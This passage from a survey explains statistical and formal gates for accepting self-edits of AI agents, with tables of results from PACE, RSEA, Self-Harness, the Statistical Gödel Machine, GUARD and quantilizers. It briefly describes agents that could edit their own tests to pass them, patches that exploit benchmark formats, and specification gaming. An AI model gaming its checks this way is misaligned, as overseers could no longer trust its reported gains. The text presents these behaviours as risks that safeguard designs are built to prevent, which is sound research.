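Shawn tested PACE on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The models answered school mathematics questions, and a separate model proposed one edit to their prompt in each round. Both gates used the same 40 tasks throughout a run. Shawn audited the adopted edits on another 120 tasks that neither gate used, and counted an edit as false if accuracy on those tasks did not rise.

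In the first experiment, Shawn planted a harmful instruction in the prompt, so removing it was a large, known improvement. The second experiment had no planted improvement, and its models sampled their answers at random, which made the scores noisier. The table gives averages over five runs for the first experiment and three for the second.

| Experiment and model | Greedy: edits adopted | Greedy: false | Greedy: accuracy change | PACE: edits adopted | PACE: accuracy change |
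|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw, 1.5B | 3.4 | 42% | +57 points | 1.0 | +57 points |
| Planted flaw, 3B | 3.0 | 30% | +54 points | 1.0 | +74 points |
| No planted flaw, 0.5B | 20.7 | 82% | −4.9 points | 0.3 | 0 points |
| No planted flaw, 1.5B | 15.3 | 72% | −3.1 points | 0.3 | −1 point |
| No planted flaw, 3B | 13.3 | 100% | 0 points | 0.0 | 0 points |

In the test with the planted flaw, PACE adopted only the real improvement. Greedy acceptance found it too, but a third of the edits it adopted on the 1.5B model and a tenth of those on the 3B model were harmful. The standard deviation of its results on the 3B model was 30 points, compared with 4 for PACE.

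When the prompt had no planted flaw, greedy acceptance kept changing it. Most of these changes did little measurable harm. On the 3B model, every adopted edit was false, yet overall accuracy did not change. The 4.9-point loss on the smallest model has a standard deviation of 3.0 points over only three runs, and the loss on the 1.5B model is even less certain.

Betting accounts for only part of PACE's advantage. A paired test with a fixed number of tasks also adopted only the real improvement in the first experiment. But PACE used about 18% fewer evaluations than greedy acceptance because it could stop early.

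The planted flaw also made the first experiment easy. On a set of 40 tasks, a candidate must lead by at least eight wins, or 20 percentage points, to pass, so an edit that adds five points would rarely pass. When Shawn planted a milder flaw that lowered performance by about 18 points, PACE gained 14 points on average. Greedy acceptance gained all 18, although 17% of the edits it adopted were harmful.

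Results were similar on a second arithmetic benchmark and on multiple-choice science questions, but all the models were small and from one family. Shawn argues that the same gate would work for changes to memory, tools and code because it needs only paired results, but the experiments changed only prompts.

### When every test uses the same tasks

The proof requires that a useless candidate has at most an even chance of winning each disagreement. A useless edit shaped by earlier results on the same 40 tasks can have a better than even chance. Shawn states the theorem for a single candidate and leaves the effect of reusing tasks to experiments. Hu and Tang say that reusing tasks voids the guarantee. Testing only the best of several candidates also voids it, since each extra candidate adds another chance of a lucky pass.

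Even with fresh tasks, the bound applies to one decision at a time, as in the 2015 method for logged data. Some methods limit errors over a whole run. For example, *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) gives each new edit a smaller share of a fixed error budget.

In practice, a paired test can still prevent most false commits on reused tasks. Sun and colleagues had a language model propose up to eight changes per round, for 200 rounds, to a program that predicts forest types. Over 30 runs with 2,000 reused examples, greedily choosing the best candidate led to 75 false commits out of about 390. Using a paired test at the 5% level, similar to PACE but with a fixed number of examples, led to 4 out of about 190. That is far fewer than the 5% limit would allow for so many tests, probably because most candidates were clearly worse than the current program and so had much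 less than a 5% chance of passing.

Despite its false commits, greedy acceptance improved on the starting program by 7.0 points, compared with 6.5 for the paired test. With 10,000 examples, both methods gained about 7.2 points.

Hu and Tang also found that fewer false commits do not necessarily produce a better final agent. None of the gates in their planned comparison, which did not include PACE, reliably beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. On a question-sorting benchmark, an ordinary paired test finished 7.4 points behind greedy acceptance with one model and 12.3 points behind with another, because it rejected real improvements.

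The losses that Shawn reported under greedy acceptance did not clearly recur either. On the bank messages, eight greedy runs ended an average of 0.6 points below the starting instruction, which is within the noise, and only four lost accuracy. The results may differ because Hu and Tang's models did not sample their answers at random, so an incumbent that scored high by chance kept that score and could block later edits. In Shawn's second experiment, the incumbent's score could vary by chance from round to round.

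A developer who wants the best average outcome may reasonably accept some false commits in exchange for more improvements, but one who has promised never to fall below the baseline needs a stricter gate and enough tasks to detect modest gains.

Testing on fresh tasks restores the conditions the proof requires. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) compares an edited agent with the unchanged one on 48 random seeds per task that no earlier evaluation had used. The edited agent completed 45.2% of its attempts and the unchanged one 41.6%, a gain of 3.6 percentage points (95% interval 1.9 to 5.2). New seeds are easy to generate, but a shop testing its agent needs new customer requests whose correct outcomes someone has already worked out.

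If fresh tasks are scarce, the developer can save some for an occasional check. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the current one on 64 tasks that the loop had never used for selection. On average, the gain measured this way was not exaggerated, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

### Falling back to the plain agent

*Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong, 2026) describes RSEA, which uses a simpler rule. The agent's prompt contains a strategy, a list of skills and a set of procedures. In each generation, the agent attempts some practice tasks, rewrites all three parts and tests the new prompt on separate validation tasks.

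The agent continues from a rewrite if the rewrite scores at least as well as the version before it. But RSEA only returns a rewrite that beats every earlier validation score, including the plain agent's. If none does, it returns the plain agent.

Nguyen and colleagues compared RSEA with the plain agent and with Dynamic Cheatsheet, which rewrites a page of notes as it works but never tests the notes on separate tasks. The WebShop score gives partial credit, up to a maximum of 1.

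| Benchmark | Test tasks | Plain agent | RSEA | Dynamic Cheatsheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 134, five runs | 64.6% | 69.3% | 70.7% |
| GAIA (general assistant questions) | 30 | 16.7% | 13.3% | not tested |
| τ-bench (retail customer service) | 60 | 41.7% | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 100 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

On WebShop, Dynamic Cheatsheet's notes lowered the agent's score by about two-thirds. Every RSEA rewrite did worse than the plain agent in validation there, so RSEA returned the plain agent. RSEA's score of 0.44 and the plain agent's 0.43 are therefore two measurements of the same agent.

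RSEA solved one task fewer than the plain agent on each of GAIA and τ-bench. Nguyen and colleagues call these results ties, but the tests are too small to rule out a serious loss. If the two versions disagreed on a quarter of the 60 τ-bench tasks, the 95% interval for the difference in success rate would extend about 13 percentage points in either direction.

It is also hard to tell how much of the difference between RSEA and Dynamic Cheatsheet comes from the gate. Agent Workflow Memory has no gate either, but it had the best scores on both τ-bench (51.7%) and WebShop (0.46). When Nguyen and colleagues removed RSEA's separate validation set on ALFWorld, the agent scored 100% on the tasks used to select it and 66.7% on the test, only slightly below the 67.3% it scored on the test with the validation set. Running RSEA without its gate on WebShop, where the rewrites did harm, would have been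 more informative.

RSEA's rule guarantees that the returned version's validation score is never below the plain agent's. This doesn't guarantee better true performance, because a useless rewrite can get a high validation score by luck, and each generation adds another chance for this to happen. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a small validation set may not protect the agent on new tasks.

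### No decline on either set

In *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the agent studies its failures on one set of tasks and proposes several small edits to its harness. It never sees its attempts at a second set. An edit passes if the number of successes does not fall on either set and rises on at least one, so a gain on the first set can't make up for a loss on the second.

The edits changed more than wording. One made the agent change course after 50 tool messages, and another told it to create the required output file early. The experiments covered three models on terminal tasks, software repairs and tasks across everyday apps. All nine final harnesses beat their starting versions on both sets, with overall gains of 3.5 to 40.6 points. The largest gain was on the app tasks, where GLM-5 rose from 44.4% to 85.0%.

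Gains of that size are hard to explain by luck. The smallest gains are less convincing, because the second set helps decide which edits to keep. For example, GLM-5's success rate on software repairs rose from 48.5% to 50.0% on the second set, one more success in 66 attempts. A third set not used in those decisions would have given a fairer measurement.

A useless edit can also pass the rule fairly easily by luck. If it changes the result on eight tasks in each set, and each change is equally likely to help or hurt, it passes about 33% of the time. A greedy rule using one such set would accept it 36% of the time. Zhang and colleagues ran each task twice, which reduces the noise but does not guarantee a fixed error rate.

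When several edits pass in the same round, the algorithm merges them and adopts the merged harness as the new incumbent without testing it separately. Edits that help individually can conflict, so it would be safer to test the merged harness first.

### Protecting particular kinds of task

Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reglos*, describe D²ACCI as a method that accepts, flags or rolls back features of an agent's memory using paired tests and checks on protected groups of tasks. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *D²ACCI*, give the full rule. Before testing, the developer chooses the protected groups, such as questions about dates or sensitive preferences. The gate then makes one of these decisions:

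- It rejects a feature that makes the agent significantly worse.
- It leaves the feature as an optional setting if the result is inconclusive or the logs don't show enough about where errors arose.
- It adopts a significantly better feature, but adds monitoring if a protected group got worse by more than a set margin.

Five tests compared a finished memory system with versions that each lacked one component. Three components gave significant gains of 1.9 to 3.7 points. The fourth, a keyword-search component, was tested on two benchmarks and changed the score by −0.4 points on one and +1.0 on the other. Going by the scores alone would mean rejecting it on the first benchmark and keeping it on the second. D²ACCI found both results inconclusive and left the component optional.

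One of the adopted components filters out memories that the user has asked the agent to forget. It gained 1.9 points on 5,000 questions, but it broke 464 of them while fixing 560. With that many questions, the gain was statistically significant (p = 0.003). PACE with bets of one half would most likely have rejected the component, because it fixed only 55% of the questions whose outcome it changed.

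Under this rule, a lower score on a protected group cannot by itself block an edit. Another adopted component lowered accuracy by 2.6 points on questions that combine several facts, and the gate only added monitoring. A shop that wants its agent to keep refusing fraudulent requests would need a stricter rule that rejects any edit that reduces those refusals.

The gate can still catch a large overall loss. According to a log in *Mi-Memory* (2026), one version merged similar memories too readily, and its score fell from 90.7% to 88.3%. Liu and colleagues describe separate records about a user's dogs becoming a single note that he had dogs. The gate reverted the change, and a later version with a stricter merging threshold reached 92.7%.

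Yang and colleagues' own gate also includes a reviewer. One model writes a patch, and a model from a different family rejects the patch if it exploits the benchmark's format. The patch then has to improve answers for a group of validation users without harming the agent's other memory abilities. Finally, the researchers measure the gain on users the loop has not seen. One patch raised the score on this final test from 63.4% to 67.7%.

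### Which gates have a theorem

PACE proves that a given candidate whose true performance is no better than the incumbent's passes a test on fresh tasks with probability at most α. Liu and colleagues give a similar bound for D²ACCI features that have no real effect. This bound relies on an ordinary paired test, so it also requires questions that did not influence the feature's design. The development log reports scores for successive versions on the same benchmark, and the bound does not cover that kind of search.

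The other gates have only a record of results.

| Gate | Comparison | What its rule guarantees | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | Incumbent | At most an α chance of adopting a given useless edit, on fresh tasks | Small models, prompt edits |
| D²ACCI | System without the feature | At most an α chance of adopting a given feature with no effect, on fresh questions | Five tests of memory components |
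| RSEA | Plain agent and all earlier versions | A validation score no lower than the plain agent's | Four benchmarks, one clear gain |
| Self-Harness | Incumbent | No measured decline on either set for each edit that passes | Gains in all nine combinations of model and benchmark |
| Reglos | Current harness | A measured gain for the validation users | A gain on unseen users |

All of these gates also depend on a scorer that marks answers correctly. Zhang and colleagues say that higher-stakes edits would need a stronger gate than a rule that rejects any edit that lowers the pass rate.

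## Keeping a long sequence of self-edits above the starting point

Suppose the shop accepts any self-edit that lowers its support agent's success rate by no more than one percentage point, since such an edit might save money by shortening the prompt. If the agent makes twenty of these edits and each lowers the rate by the full point, its success rate falls from 60% to 40%. The rule allows all twenty because the shop compares each edit with the incumbent, which gets worse after every edit, instead of with the original agent.

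A rule that tolerates no loss can also fail over time, because each test adds another chance of error. If twenty useless edits each have a 5% chance of passing a separate test, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%.

### Bio-creep in medical software

Drug researchers first met this problem in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new drug is at most slightly worse than an existing one. If each trial compares the new drug with the most recently approved one, the approved drugs can get gradually worse, which researchers call bio-creep.

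*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies the same risk in diagnostic software. At the time, the US Food and Drug Administration approved only "locked" algorithms, which do not change after approval. It had just proposed letting manufacturers release updates under a protocol agreed in advance, but had not specified what the protocol should require.

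Diagnostic software usually has at least two scores. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients it detects, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. In the simulations, an update was acceptable if neither score fell by more than five points and at least one rose. The simulated manufacturer alternated between updates that lowered sensitivity by 2.5 points and raised specificity by 1.25, and updates that did the reverse. Each update was acceptable, but every two consecutive updates together lowered both scores by 1.25 points.

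The table shows the average results after 200 rounds.

| Policy | An update has to pass a test against | Updates approved | Final sensitivity | Final specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | No updates allowed | 0 | 78.8% | 78.7% |
| Reset | The latest approved version | 8.9 | 71.5% | 71.9% |
| Baseline | The original version | 1.2 | 77.9% | 77.8% |
| Bad approval count | Every version approved so far | 1.0 | 77.8% | 78.1% |

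Testing every update against the original is the simplest defence, since the allowed loss then applies only once instead of building up. But this policy, called Baseline, lets the system lose any later gains. In another simulation, the proposed updates improved for a while, then alternately declined and improved. The original version scored about 70% on both measures. Baseline finished at 75%, while the policy that tested against every approved version finished at 80%.

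That last policy runs its comparisons from the oldest version to the newest and stops at the first failure. It can approve a bad update only if the update passes the first comparison it should fail. The chance of wrongly approving it is therefore no higher than that comparison's error rate, however many versions there are.

Feng and colleagues set the policy to allow an average of at most 0.2 bad approvals in any window of 15 rounds. Each new proposal uses part of this allowance, which becomes available again once the proposal has left the window. Otherwise, later proposals would face ever stricter tests until almost nothing could pass, a problem statisticians call alpha-death.

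A policy that limits bad approvals can lower average performance when most updates are good. In one simulation, the manufacturer retrained the same model on a growing set of data. Approving every update gave an average sensitivity of 92% over the run, compared with 83% for the limiting policy, although both finished at about 95%.

The limit on bad approvals also depends on the ranking of versions staying roughly constant. When Feng and colleagues simulated updates that were better at some times but worse on average, the same policy ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for the original version. They suggest that experts could review the software thoroughly every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling updates in between.

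### From formal proof to statistical evidence

A stricter approach requires every change to be an improvement. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only when it has found a formal proof that the rewrite is more useful than carrying on as before, which includes continuing to search for other rewrites. The machine can reason about uncertainty, but it needs a mathematical model of its environment that is good enough to support the proof, and nobody has such a model of a shop's customers or of the language model that answers them.

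Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof with a statistical test. A candidate has to show that it scores higher than the incumbent on a fixed measure. The test becomes stricter with each attempt, and at attempt k the chance of wrongly accepting a candidate may be at most

α_k = δ / [k(k + 1)]

With δ = 5%, this allows 2.5% at the first attempt, 0.83% at the second and 0.012% at the twentieth. The total never exceeds δ, because 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1) and the intermediate terms cancel in the sum. Failed attempts count too, so every rejected edit makes the next test harder to pass.

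The theorem states that the probability of ever making a false commit is at most δ. The proof takes two steps:

1. Given everything that has happened before attempt k, the chance of a false commit at that attempt is at most α_k.
2. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. Here that sum is α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + …, which is at most δ.

The attempts don't have to be independent, so the agent can learn from earlier tests when it chooses its next edit. But each test has to be valid given that history. Developers usually ensure this by choosing the candidate before sampling fresh tasks. They can also draw new random samples from a large fixed pool, but the guarantee then covers only performance on that pool.

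If the agent makes no false commits, every adopted edit improves it. With probability at least 1 − δ, it therefore never falls below its baseline, as long as the scoring rule and the mix of tasks stay the same.

Other schedules also work. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) halves the allowance each time, which leaves the twentieth attempt an allowance of about one in 21 million. If the shop knows how many attempts it will make, it can divide δ equally among them, as it could with the 2015 method for logged data. The betting test from PACE can use these schedules too. On the k(k + 1) schedule, a candidate's wealth at the twentieth attempt has to reach 8,400 instead of 20, so with bets of one half it needs 23 straight wins instead of eight.

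### An evaluator the agent can't change

Wu and colleagues put the scoring program, access to the test data, the test itself and the record of past attempts outside the agent's control, because an agent that could edit its own tests could pass all of them. The support agent could rewrite its prompts, memory and tools, but not the file of test conversations or the counter k. Restarting the software must not reset k. The system also has to set aside α_k before it reads any results, so that an interrupted test still counts as an attempt.

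A change to the scoring rule needs its own justification, because a test under the old rule can't support it.

Even a protected evaluator can miss a steady decline if it measures the wrong thing. Moser and colleagues construct a series of programs for a gate that stops every test after a fixed time. The original program can solve 2k problems, but none within the time limit, so its measured score is zero. Over the run, the measured score rises to k while the number of problems the program can solve given enough time falls from 2k to k. The theorem above would still hold for the measured score. They suggest keeping the short time limit for routine tests and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer one.

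### False commits in 2,000 simulated runs

Wu and colleagues tested their method on a program that calculates integrals. The program had seven possible settings, and its score was the share of 36 problems that it solved accurately enough. With so few settings, the researchers could calculate the true effect of every change. Each of the 2,000 runs had 40 rounds of proposals.

| Rule for adopting a change | Runs with a false commit | Final score | Paired evaluations per run |
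|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |
| Better on eight sampled problems | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| The same screen, then a test at 5% | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| The same screen, then the shrinking schedule | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |

With screening alone, 76.5% of runs made a false commit, and each of those runs included at least one harmful commit. The Statistical Gödel Machine made no false commits and finished two points higher than screening alone, but it needed about nine times as many evaluations. Screening alone still finished far above the starting score, so a run can end well above its baseline despite harmful commits.

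The experiment also gives no reason to prefer the shrinking schedule to a 5% test each time. The 5% test did equally well and used slightly fewer resources. When the researchers required more accurate answers, even the eight-problem screen made no errors and reached the same final score as the stricter methods.

In simulations with noisier evidence, the shrinking schedule reduced false commits from 3–4% of runs to about 0.2%, but nearly all the false commits it prevented would have had no effect on performance. It also missed real improvements. When the available gains were small, it adopted about 0.3 improvements per run, compared with 1.3 for the repeated 5% test, and ended with a quarter of the total gain.

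Wu and colleagues also tried the method on an image classifier, with 25,000 paired comparisons per attempt. The first candidate was 11.9 points more accurate than the incumbent and passed. The second had looked 0.4 points better during development, but it won 401 of the comparisons and lost 405, with the rest tied, so the gate kept the incumbent. The experiment shows that the procedure can run on a real learning system, but two attempts are too few to measure its long-run error rate.

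### A year of conversations to confirm two points

To detect a true gain of μ with probability 1 − β, the following number of paired tasks is enough under the bound that Wu and colleagues give:

n = (2 / μ²) × [ √ln(1/α_k) + √ln(1/β) ]²

For a gain of two percentage points, 2/μ² is 5,000, and an 80% chance of detecting it means β is 0.2. At the first attempt, with δ = 0.05, the squared bracket is about 10.2, so the test needs about 51,000 paired tasks. At the twentieth, the squared bracket is about 18.3, so the test needs about 91,000. All twenty attempts together need about 1.58 million. The shop handles 1,000 conversations a week, so the first test would take almost a year and the full series about 30 years.

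The bound requires very few assumptions about the data, and a more efficient test would need fewer tasks. If the two versions get different results on 20% of tasks, an ordinary paired test needs roughly 3,900 tasks at the first attempt and 10,200 at the twentieth. Under either calculation, detecting a gain of ten points would take about a twenty-fifth as many tasks as detecting a gain of two.

If the shop instead limits every test to the same number of tasks, later improvements will rarely pass. Wu and colleagues calculate this for one modest improvement and a limit of 512 observations. Their test accepts the improvement 29% of the time at an error rate of 5%, but less than 5% of the time at the error rate scheduled for the tenth attempt. Even the best possible test would accept it less than 15% of the time at that rate.

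They also prove that, with such a limit in this simulated setting, the system will adopt only finitely many edits, even if it runs forever. It therefore can't meet both requirements in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, which are limited total risk and unlimited improvement. The gate in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, which builds on the Statistical Gödel Machine, may likewise keep rejecting edits indefinitely.

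The shop could start a new error budget every year, which would make the tests easier to pass. But with a budget of 5% a year, the bound on the chance of a false commit would reach 25% after five years.

### Weighing repairs against losses

A test of the average doesn't show whether an edit has damaged tasks that the agent used to solve. The Two-Gate rule of Cai and colleagues therefore checks failed and previously solved tasks separately. It rests on this inequality:

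J(candidate) − J(incumbent) ≥ L − (1 − Z) × d

Z is the incumbent's failure rate. L is the increase in the overall success rate from better results on tasks the incumbent failed. The candidate's results on previously solved tasks may change by at most d on average, and the inequality covers the worst case, in which the whole change is a loss.

Suppose the support agent fails 40% of its tasks and an edit repairs a quarter of those, so L is 10 points. If d is 15%, the edit can lose at most 0.6 × 15 = 9 points on the other tasks, so the overall gain is at least one point. If d is 20%, the possible loss is 12 points, more than the gain.

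In practice, the developer has to estimate these quantities. A candidate passes if its estimated L is at least a threshold τ, its estimated change on solved tasks is at most d, and

Δ = τ − ε_L − (1 − Z + ε_Z) × (d + ε_D) > 0

Here Z is the estimated failure rate, and the three ε terms are margins for error in the estimates. The candidate's true gain is then at least Δ, except with a small probability that the developer sets in advance.

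Reducing these margins can take a very large number of runs. To illustrate the rule's limits, Cai and colleagues assume 1,000 failed tasks, a separate sample of 2,000 tasks, and 20,000 runs of each version on every task they evaluate. For an agent that fails 40% of its tasks, this comes to about 88 million runs per candidate. Even then, with d = 5%, the candidate would have to repair nearly 60% of the failed tasks under their formulas.

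Their own experiment used a related rule with far fewer tests. A model proposed 288 changes to a harness for data-science programming, and the researchers checked them on sets of 48 tasks. Only two passed. On separate tasks, 26% to 39% of the proposals appeared to meet the target, depending on how the model generated them. Further runs confirmed that one rejected proposal would have gained at least 5.6 points on those tasks.

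### Adding up the guaranteed gains

When the agent adopts several edits, their guaranteed gains add up. If the failure probabilities of all the steps total at most β, then with probability at least 1 − β,

J(final agent) − J(original agent) ≥ the sum of Δ over all adopted edits

The proof adds up the error probabilities, as in the theorem for the Statistical Gödel Machine. After each adoption, the developer has to collect a new sample of solved and failed tasks, because the old labels describe the previous agent and the developer has already used the old sample in selecting the new agent.

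Success rates can't exceed 100%, so the number of edits an agent can adopt is also limited. An agent that starts at 60% can adopt at most twenty edits if each is guaranteed to add two percentage points.

Each edit may also change the results on some solved tasks, and these changes can accumulate even while the average rises. Cai and colleagues bound the total change, but their bound generally grows with each adopted edit.

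Under the theorem, every change in the mix of tasks reduces the guaranteed gain by the size of that change. Size is measured by total variation distance, the share of tasks that would have to be replaced to turn the old mix into the new one. Suppose the agent adopts five edits over ten weeks, each with a guaranteed gain of two percentage points, and 2% of the task mix changes each week. The guaranteed gains total 10 points and the deductions total 20, so the final success rate could be as much as 10 points lower than the original agent's.

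That compares the final agent on December's tasks with the original agent on October's, so the shop would still need to run the frozen copy on current tasks to find out whether adapting helped.

### A ceiling set by the test

The Two-Gate rule stops working when the agent becomes good enough. An agent that solves 95% of its tasks can gain at most five more points. If d is 10%, the rule has to allow for a loss of 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 points on solved tasks, so no edit can pass. Cai and colleagues prove that the rule can accept a further improvement only while

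J(incumbent) < 1 − (1 − Z) × d − ε

where ε is the combined measurement error. With d = 10% and perfect measurement, the support agent reaches this ceiling at a success rate of about 91%. With a measurement error of two points, it does so at about 89%.

The ceiling exists partly because the rule counts every allowed change as a loss. An alternative, which Cai and colleagues call Measured-margin, subtracts only the candidate's losses in testing, plus a margin for error. It can accept an edit that repairs some of the remaining failures and breaks nothing, even above the original ceiling.

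Testing still takes more runs near 100%, because the remaining gains are small. Cai and colleagues construct cases where halving the gap to a perfect score at least doubles the number of runs any reliable test needs. The number of runs they prove sufficient grows much faster.

### GUARD and the agent's own checklist

All of these rules need a trustworthy score for each task, which a live service may not have. *GUARD* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works without an outside grader. Before each task, a language model writes a checklist from the instructions and the available tools. Afterwards, automatic checks and a model reviewer mark which items the agent met, giving a score from 0 to 100.

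In each round, the system proposes several edits and tests the best one against the current version. It adopts the edit only if the average score rises by more than the loss on tasks that got worse, averaged over all tasks. Ignoring very small changes, the total gain on improved tasks must therefore be more than twice the total loss on tasks that got worse.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, on a fixed set of tasks, the recorded score never falls. This follows directly from the rule that the system adopts an edit only when that score rises. The proof does not rule out a lucky score, an error by the reviewer or a checklist that leaves out something important.

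The theorem also bounds the expected checklist score, but the bound subtracts a margin for luck. With 30 tasks, one run per task, five rounds and up to three candidates tested per round, that margin can reach 66 points out of 100. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is not a useful certificate at the number of tasks they tested. The guarantee also doesn't carry over when the set of tasks changes.

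The experimental results are better than the theorem would lead one to expect. The experiments used four streams of tasks that changed without warning, for example from database queries to using other software tools. GUARD's average score on the official tests did not fall after any of the 12 blocks of tasks, while some earlier methods scored below the unmodified agent. On a different benchmark, a model judged each edit by reviewing past sessions instead of running the tasks again. It approved the winning edit in all 24 rounds, so this is little evidence that this form of the gate can stop a bad edit.

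### Proving that an agent obeys a rule

Formal proof is practical for goals narrower than overall usefulness. In *SEVerA*, Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026) have a language model write agents as programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. The user states rules that every output must obey. For the shop, one rule might be that the agent never issues a refund before checking the order.

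Language models can produce almost any text, so each call to a model has a contract, a condition that its output must meet. A wrapper around the call checks the output and calls the model again if it fails. After repeated failures, the program uses a fallback that the proof checker has already verified. The checker proves that the whole program obeys the user's rules for every valid input.

The proof doesn't depend on the model's weights, so it still holds if developers keep training the model. If the agent's program changes, the checker has to verify it again. The new proof uses up no error budget, so the guarantee that the agent obeys the rules is as strong for the hundredth version as for the first.

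Banerjee and colleagues tested this on a benchmark of airline customer service, which has rules on matters such as refunds and booking changes. They cite earlier work in which unconstrained agents broke such rules in 68% to 76% of interactions. Their agent broke none, and it passed 52.6% of the tasks with a small open model.

That agent still failed almost half of its tasks while obeying every rule. An agent that refused all refunds would also satisfy the shop's rule, and Banerjee and colleagues note that many programs that meet the specification earn very little reward. They use training and testing to improve task success, without a guarantee. The proofs also depend on the user's rules and on the programs that check those rules. A program can check whether the agent looked up an order before paying a refund, but writing one that decides whether a reply solved the customer's problem is much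 harder.

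## Limiting departure from trusted behaviour

Keeping an adaptive system close to behaviour that people already trust limits even harms that nobody has thought to measure. By contrast, tests find only harms that their scorers can detect, and proofs exclude only harms that someone has written a rule against.

Suppose the shop's support agent reveals one customer's address to another in 1 of every 100,000 conversations. If an update makes no conversation more than twice as likely as before, leaks can rise to at most 2 in 100,000. More generally, let c(a) be the harm that action a causes, which is zero or more, and suppose π_new(a) ≤ β × π_old(a) for every action. Then

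Σ π_new(a) × c(a) ≤ β × Σ π_old(a) × c(a)

The left side is the new policy's expected harm and the right side is β times the old policy's. The developer doesn't need to know c. An "action" can be one reply or a whole conversation, as long as the agent faces the same mix of customers as before.

This cap on the likelihood ratio is useful mainly for rare harms. If the agent fails 40% of its tasks, a cap of 2 allows it to fail 80%, and a cap of 1.1 allows 44%. A cap of 1 allows no change, because probabilities add up to one and so no action can become less likely unless another becomes more likely. A cap alone therefore can't guarantee that a changed agent solves as many tasks as its baseline.

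### Trust regions

In reinforcement learning, a trust region is a range of policies close enough to the current one that estimates from its data are still a reasonable guide. Kakade and Langford (2002) gave an early form of the idea in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. They considered a learner that estimates the value of each action under its current policy and then switches to whichever actions look best. This can worsen performance, because the new policy may lead to states that the old one rarely visited and handle them badly.

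Their method, conservative policy iteration, makes only part of the switch:

π_new = (1 − α) × π_old + α × π′

Here π′ is the proposed policy and α is the share of decisions it makes. Let A be the average gain from letting π′ choose one action before the old policy resumes, measured in the states that the old policy visits. Let ε be the largest such gain or loss in any single state. Kakade and Langford prove that the return rises by at least

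[α / (1 − γ)] × [ A − 2αγε / (1 − γ(1 − α)) ]

When α is small, the gain is roughly proportional to α and the penalty to α². If A is positive, a small enough step therefore always increases the return, which a cap on the likelihood ratio does not guarantee.

The steps and their guaranteed gains can be tiny. With returns between 0 and 1, a discount γ of 0.95 and an A of 0.02, the step size that Kakade and Langford recommend lets π′ make one decision in 4,000 and guarantees a gain of 0.00005. That gain is in the return from states drawn from a chosen distribution. They assume that the learner can restart from those states, but a shop can't put a customer back in the middle of a conversation. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) adds that no version of the method keeps its step-by-step guarantee when the learner approximates values, as a neural network does.

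Many later methods limit the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, an average measure of how far one policy's probabilities are from another's. *explained simply quantilizers*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, says that developers commonly add a penalty on this divergence when they train language models on human feedback. But because the divergence is an average, it can stay small even when a rare behaviour becomes much more common. If address leaks rose from 1 in 100,000 conversations to 1 in 100, the KL divergence would be only about 0.06, roughly the same as if an agent raised its share of refunds from 20% to 35%. A cap on the likelihood ratio would treat these changes very differently, because leaks became 1,000 times as likely and refunds less than twice as likely.

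### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers in a paper presented in 2016. Quantilizers are meant for systems whose score leaves out something people care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of a program that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

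A quantilizer ranks the baseline's possible actions by a proxy score, keeps the best fraction q of the baseline's behaviour (the top 10% if q = 0.1), and picks at random from that fraction. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times the baseline's. If q = 0.01 and the baseline causes a certain harm once in 100,000 conversations, the quantilizer causes it at most once in 1,000. It reaches that limit only if every harmful conversation is in the top 1%. If the score is unrelated to the harm, the rate stays at 1 in 100,000.

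A developer can get the same limit by drawing n replies from the baseline and using the one with the highest score. Any given reply is at most n times as likely to appear among n replies as in a single draw, so choosing the best of 100 raises the rate of any harm at most 100-fold.

The multiplier holds even if nobody measures harm, but it protects people only if the baseline rarely causes harm. With the same q, if the baseline causes harm in one in 1,000 conversations, the adaptive system could cause harm in one in ten. Confirming that the baseline is safe enough can also take a long time. To show with 95% confidence that a harm occurs less than once in 100,000 conversations, the shop would need about 300,000 conversations without any such harm. At 1,000 conversations a week, that would take almost six years, and someone would have to be able to recognise the harm.

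The guarantee can also help the developer choose q if they can put an upper limit on the baseline's average hidden cost. Suppose this average is at most 0.01 per conversation, on the same scale as the proxy score.

| Fraction kept (q) | Average proxy score | Largest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copy the baseline) | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
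| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 | −0.01 |

In this example, moderate selection gives the best guarantee, and stronger selection could cancel everything the agent gains.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that no other strategy has a better guarantee if the developer knows only this limit and that hidden effects are never beneficial. It then shows that the guarantee disappears if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad. The baseline's hidden benefits and harms might cancel out on average, but a quantilizer could keep the harmful actions and drop the beneficial ones.

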